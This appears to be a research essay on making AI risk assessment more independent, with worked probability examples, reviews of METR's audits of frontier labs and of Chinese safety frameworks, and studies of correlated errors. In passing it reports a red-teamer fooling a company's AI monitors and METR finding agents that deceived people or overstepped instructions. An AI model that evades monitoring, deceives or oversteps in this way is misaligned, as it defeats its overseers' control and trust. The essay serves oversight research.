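A company that doesn't test for a danger provides no second opinion on it. Suppose two companies have similar models, and there is a 20% chance that both models are dangerous. A test detects the danger 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If one company tests its model and finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 5%. If the other company runs an independent test and also finds nothing, the chance falls to 1%. If the second company instead releases its model without testing, the chance stays at about 5%, although an observer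 who counted releases might think both companies had found their models safe.

Such a company can also make the unilateralist's curse worse, even though its errors are independent of everyone else's. In the original example, adding a fifth unbiased developer to a group of four raises the chance from 50% to 58% that someone takes a step worth −1. If the fifth developer instead overlooks a danger that accounts for 2 units of harm, it values the step at +1 on average, and the chance that someone goes ahead rises to 92%. Including its estimate in an average would also make the group's judgment worse, raising the chance that the average favours the step from 2% with the four unbiased developers to 9% with all five.

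Chinese researchers also test for some dangers that leading Western companies neglect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have no threshold for large-scale manipulation, but the Shanghai laboratory tests for persuasion. Its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed most of the evaluated models in the yellow zone for persuasion. No model crossed a red line for any of the seven dangers covered, and none reached the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. An update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), under the same title, again covers persuasion, along with deception and self-replication. The Shanghai laboratory can therefore offer Western companies a second opinion on persuasion that they might otherwise lack.

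Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The main Shanghai framework still covers loss of control, so they are not claiming that the danger is unreal. But the omission is questionable because they also stress that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which would make it harder to stop one that was acting against people's wishes.

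### What Chinese leaders say about catastrophe

Several heads of Western companies have estimated the chance that AI ends in disaster. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai appear not to have given comparable estimates, so it is unclear whether they are more or less worried. Z.ai wrote in its model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". This is a useful admission of error, but it concerns one ability and not the long-run danger.

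Chinese officials and scientists have spoken more plainly. In September 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined foreign experts in asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's official cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could outpace human foresight and control. More than 1,200 employees of Western companies had raised a similar concern in their petition two months earlier. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, called the change in Chinese policy a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control.

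The same official framework makes innovation and development the first priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly judged that Chinese leaders were concerned about safety but wanted above all to promote economic growth. This priority might make a Chinese company more willing to accept a known risk, but it would not make the company's estimate of that risk more independent of Western estimates. An American company rushing to stay ahead could trust the same reassuring test as a Chinese company rushing to catch up.

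## How can AI risk assessment be made more independent?

Someone who judges risk less accurately than the developers can still improve the developers' judgment considerably, as long as they make different mistakes from the developers. Suppose ten insiders, such as the safety teams of companies that share tests and methods, each estimate the value of a step. If each insider's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average error is 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. Adding ten more insiders of the same kind would lower it only to 0.81.

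Now suppose the ten add one outsider instead, whose errors have a variance of 2 and no correlation with theirs. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the outsider 29% of the weight. The variance of the result is

1 / (1/0.82 + 1/2) = 0.58

If everyone acted on this combined estimate, they would take a step with a value of −1 in 9.5% of cases, compared with 13.5% using ten insiders' estimates alone and 13.3% using twenty.

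The outsider's weight doesn't have to be exactly right. Weighting the outsider the same as each of the ten insiders gives a variance of 0.69, and giving the outsider half the total weight gives 0.71. It matters much more whether the outsider's errors are unrelated to the insiders'. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with each insider's errors, even the best weighting only reduces the variance to 0.81, so adding the outsider does about as little as adding ten more insiders. At a correlation of 0.58, adding the outsider doesn't reduce the variance.

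An outsider can also help expose a bias that the insiders share. If the insiders are too optimistic by 1 on average and the outsider is unbiased, the average gap between their estimates will be about twice its standard error after a dozen questions. Both sides then have a reason to find out which of them is wrong, since the gap alone doesn't show that.

### Judging a step without the power to take it

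The same outsider would increase the risk if it were another developer. If any of the ten insiders can proceed alone, there is a 37% chance that at least one takes the step worth −1. Giving ten more insiders that power raises the chance to 43%, but giving it to just the one outsider instead raises it to 52%. An independent estimate is informative because it can be right when the others are wrong, but an independent developer can also cause harm by mistakenly proceeding when the others have correctly held back.

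It therefore makes sense to diversify the people who can assess a step and object to it, but not the people who can take it alone. This is a reason not to fund a new AI company on the grounds that its founders think differently. The founders could offer their opinions, which might be valuable, without building a frontier model.

If the outsider has a veto, the bad step goes ahead only when the outsider and at least one insider favour it, which happens 9% of the time instead of 37%. But the veto also blocks a good step, one worth +1, 27% of the time, whereas the ten insiders would all pass it up only 3.5% of the time. If the insiders act on the combined estimate instead, they take the bad step 9.5% of the time and pass up the good one equally often. This is nearly as safe as a veto and blocks fewer good steps, but it relies on developers to follow an estimate they may not like.

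Using several assessors can recreate the unilateralist's curse if a developer chooses which one to believe. Suppose five unbiased assessors make independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, and a developer needs only one favourable report to proceed. If the step's true value is −1, the developer has a 58% chance of getting a favourable report. This is the same as the chance that at least one of five developers would proceed if each relied on its own equally accurate estimate. To prevent this, developers would have to name their assessors in advance and let them publish unfavourable reports too.

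### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues discuss widening a vote beyond those able to take the step, to include everyone competent enough to evaluate it or everyone it would affect. In one of their examples, two of the three agents able to act are in favour, while nearly all of the millions of people affected think the step would do harm. They also consider narrowing the vote, for instance by leaving out a nation that wants a say but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They don't settle who should vote, though they note that those able to act are often easy to identify.

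The case for including organisations that decided against building frontier AI seems strong. In the earlier example, where the more optimistic half of organisations entered the field, a majority vote among five of them wrongly approved a step with a value of −1 in 15% of cases. Adding four more voters from the same half would lower this to 9%, while adding four from the half that stayed out would lower it to 0.5%. With those four outsiders, the vote would still almost never block a step worth +1. The real improvement would be smaller, because organisations that have never built such a system probably understand it less well.

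### Writing estimates down before talking

Collecting written estimates before anyone speaks is an easy way to preserve whatever independence a group already has. Suppose five assessors make independent errors with a variance of 1. If they write their estimates down first, the variance of the average is 0.2. If one of them speaks first and the other four move halfway towards that estimate, the first speaker's original estimate gets 60% of the weight in the average and each of the others gets 10%. The variance of the average is then 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, the same as for 2.5 independent estimates, even though the five estimates look more consistent.

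In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Students who learned what others had answered gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that social influence can do more harm when a crowd starts with a bias, because the answers then cluster around the biased value and look like agreement.

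Social influence isn't always harmful. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect depends jointly on how centralised the group's network is and how the initial estimates are distributed. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that groups whose members learn from one another can outperform their best member, and that relying on people who resist influence has made collective estimates more accurate.

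This mixed evidence is a reason to write estimates down before discussing them. The group can still talk and revise, then compare the two sets of estimates once the answer is known. If it talks first, it can't recover the original estimates. AI developers could do the same by giving a third party a numerical estimate before reading a competitor's assessment. But this only protects differences that already exist, so developers who trust the same faulty test will still make the same mistake.

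### Pretending to disagree

A group in which nobody disagrees can assign someone to argue the other side. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments on this technique found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply took an expert's recommendation. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely held the minority view led others to produce more and better solutions than devil's advocates did.

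The two findings are compatible, since a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still not as good as a sincere dissenter. The difference could be large when the error is shared. An employee told to attack the company's risk assessment has usually learned from the same evidence as the people who wrote it, while a sincere dissenter may know something they don't. Colleagues can also dismiss the employee's criticism as part of the exercise.

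A critic's sincerity matters less when the critic can demonstrate the flaw. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, played the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors' failure was clear even though the researcher was only playing a role. They would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks such an attack would be very hard for current models. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

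Testing can't settle most disputed judgments about catastrophic risk. A tester can show that a monitor fails today, but not that a future model will turn against its developer.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises one from April and May 2023. Participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

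| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the two groups' median estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart. Persuasion accounted for little of the small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Sceptics tended to assume that the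 world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. METR's 2026 risk assessment is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. METR found that AI agents inside companies could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

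The institute recruited the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. Their estimates may therefore share errors, and a panel of only such experts would have missed the sceptics' view. Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would most likely treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but some may defer to their friends.

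Bringing in people with a different outlook produced different estimates but did not settle how to combine them. The arithmetic mean of the two final medians is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. The outsider calculation avoids this problem only by assuming that everyone knows how accurate each estimate is. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the study, therefore presents it as an exploration of the method's limits. The groups may have been closer on policy than in their estimates, since some sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as very high.

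### Who checks the companies now

Several kinds of outsider already assess frontier AI, with different access, funding and freedom to publish:

| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Any open-weight model, and closed models if the developer cooperates | Taxpayers | The institute and its government |
| METR reviewing a company's risk report | Unredacted report and some internal material | METR's donors | METR, apart from confidential material |
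| METR's 2026 pilot | Four companies' most capable internal models and some private information | METR's donors | METR, but each company approves the release of its private evidence |
| Developers testing each other | Whatever the other company grants | The developers | The developers |
| Proposed independent auditors | Depends on law or contract | Undecided | Undecided |

Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI don't need revenue from AI companies, and they can test open-weight models without permission. They still depend heavily on developers' cooperation to test closed models, although leading developers have promised the UK government early or priority access. A government may also want its country's companies to succeed, which could bias what it chooses to test or publish.

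METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it significant free use of their models. METR also receives funding from UK AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office, so it is not entirely separate from the government assessors. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should make it harder for any single funder to sway it.

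### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR's early reviews for Anthropic checked the company's own risk assessments instead of producing separate ones. In a pilot, METR (2025) received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, a draft review by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the internal review and METR's review alongside the company's conclusions in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared five passages that it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026).

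This access probably makes METR's judgment more accurate, but reading a company's internal review can also bias an outsider towards the company's opinion. An assessor could reduce this effect by writing down its own estimate before reading the review.

Another review, published by METR in May 2026, is better evidence of independence. Anthropic had concluded in February that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by greatly speeding up research before automating it completely.

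METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed in the end because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An outside review done months after a release comes too late to stop it, though it can improve later decisions. METR has tested some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but the companies still decided whether to proceed.

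Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* recommended that it at least do so next time. METR later published reviews of two sections, the second in November. If a body other than management routinely commissioned such reviews, the company would have less influence over who assessed it and when.

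### The pilot with four companies

In early 2026 METR came closer to making its own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it private information, such as how their staff used AI agents. METR asked what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks. It knew of no flagrant attempt by the agents to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

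METR wrote a private report for each company. According to posts reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR therefore had a good deal of freedom for an assessor that needs the companies' permission to do its work. A company can still refuse to take part next time, and it can stop METR from publishing evidence that would help others check its reasoning.

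METR's assessment covered four companies at a point in time rather than one model at its release. METR thinks this approach is more promising because AI agents can cause harm inside a company before any customer uses them. But METR accepted some of the companies' claims without verifying them, such as that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If all four companies were wrong about the effects of their training, METR would have repeated the error.

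Confidentiality makes it harder for other outsiders to catch such mistakes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Companies have reason to insist on these rules. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believed that no sensitive information had leaked.

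### Rivals and auditors

Developers have the skill and computing power to test one another's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, favours more of this cross-testing, partly because it "avoids blind spots unique to individual labs".

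A developer can see some of another developer's blind spots, but it is much less likely to find one that both companies share. Felstead also has in mind standardised tests that companies design and run together for consistency. Such tests would make results easier to compare and might be more accurate, but they would increase the correlation between developers' errors. To preserve independence, companies should share their incidents and raw results freely while continuing to design some of their tests separately.

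Companies may avoid even useful cooperation for fear of breaking competition law. An agreement to pause, for example, could look like an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what the law allows, and Felstead proposes legal safe harbours for safety work. Companies can also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research and runs an information-sharing arrangement, but has published few details of how the sharing works.

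Independent auditors would have a more formal role. METR, in an early discussion of whether to become one, wrote that this would depend on whether governments wanted to do the work themselves, whether companies would give enough access, and whether METR could hire the right people without neglecting its research. Even a formal auditor could share the company's errors or fear losing the company as a client. Both problems would be smaller if a regulator chose the auditor, a levy on all developers paid for it, and the law guaranteed access and publication.

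### Separate work, similar mistakes

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and using the majority output. This technique, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

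Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 130 times expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. One Virginia program and one California program failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected from their individual failure rates if their failures were independent.

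About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point in the middle. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

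Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, careful developers could make fewer errors overall but have a larger proportion of them in common. Discouraging developers from talking to each other would do little to reduce that proportion.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers were students with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed only that engineers should not calculate the technique's reliability as if failures were independent, not that the technique never works. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version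 programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying N-version programming again because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. AI models often make the same mistakes, so these extra versions may add less reliability than they would if their errors were independent.

Hardware engineers work out how several components could fail for the same reason, then change the design to make that less likely, rather than relying on separate teams to avoid common faults. An AI regulator could similarly ask one assessor to start from capability tests, another from records of real incidents and a third from the ways the safeguards could fail. It could then check which assumptions all three still share.

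### One outsider for every company

An assessor used by many developers can introduce errors that they all share. Suppose five developers make independent errors with a variance of 1, and each averages its own estimate with that of an equally accurate outside assessor. If they all use different assessors, at least one developer takes a step whose true value is −1 34% of the time, and all five take it about three times in a million. If they all use the same assessor, the chance that at least one takes it falls to 24%, but the chance that all five do rises to 0.4%.

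One shared assessor is safer than five separate ones when a single mistake would do all the damage. Having all five assess the same step and publish their estimates to every developer is safer still. If developers weighted the estimates correctly, at least one of them would take the bad step only about 2% of the time. This would cost more than one assessor, and developers would have to trust more outsiders with their secrets.

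The assessors would also have to differ from one another, which is hard in such a small field. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board. METR also proposed the idea of safety frameworks. It could therefore easily have learned some of the same mistaken assumptions as the companies it assesses. Neither connection suggests that METR is dishonest, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is honest.

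Specialists from other fields, such as nuclear or aviation safety, might not share those assumptions, but they would know less about AI. In the example of ten insiders, adding an equally accurate assessor whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with theirs lowers the variance from 0.82 to 0.70. Adding instead a specialist from another field, whose errors are three times as large but uncorrelated with anyone else's, lowers it to 0.75. Adding both lowers it to 0.65.
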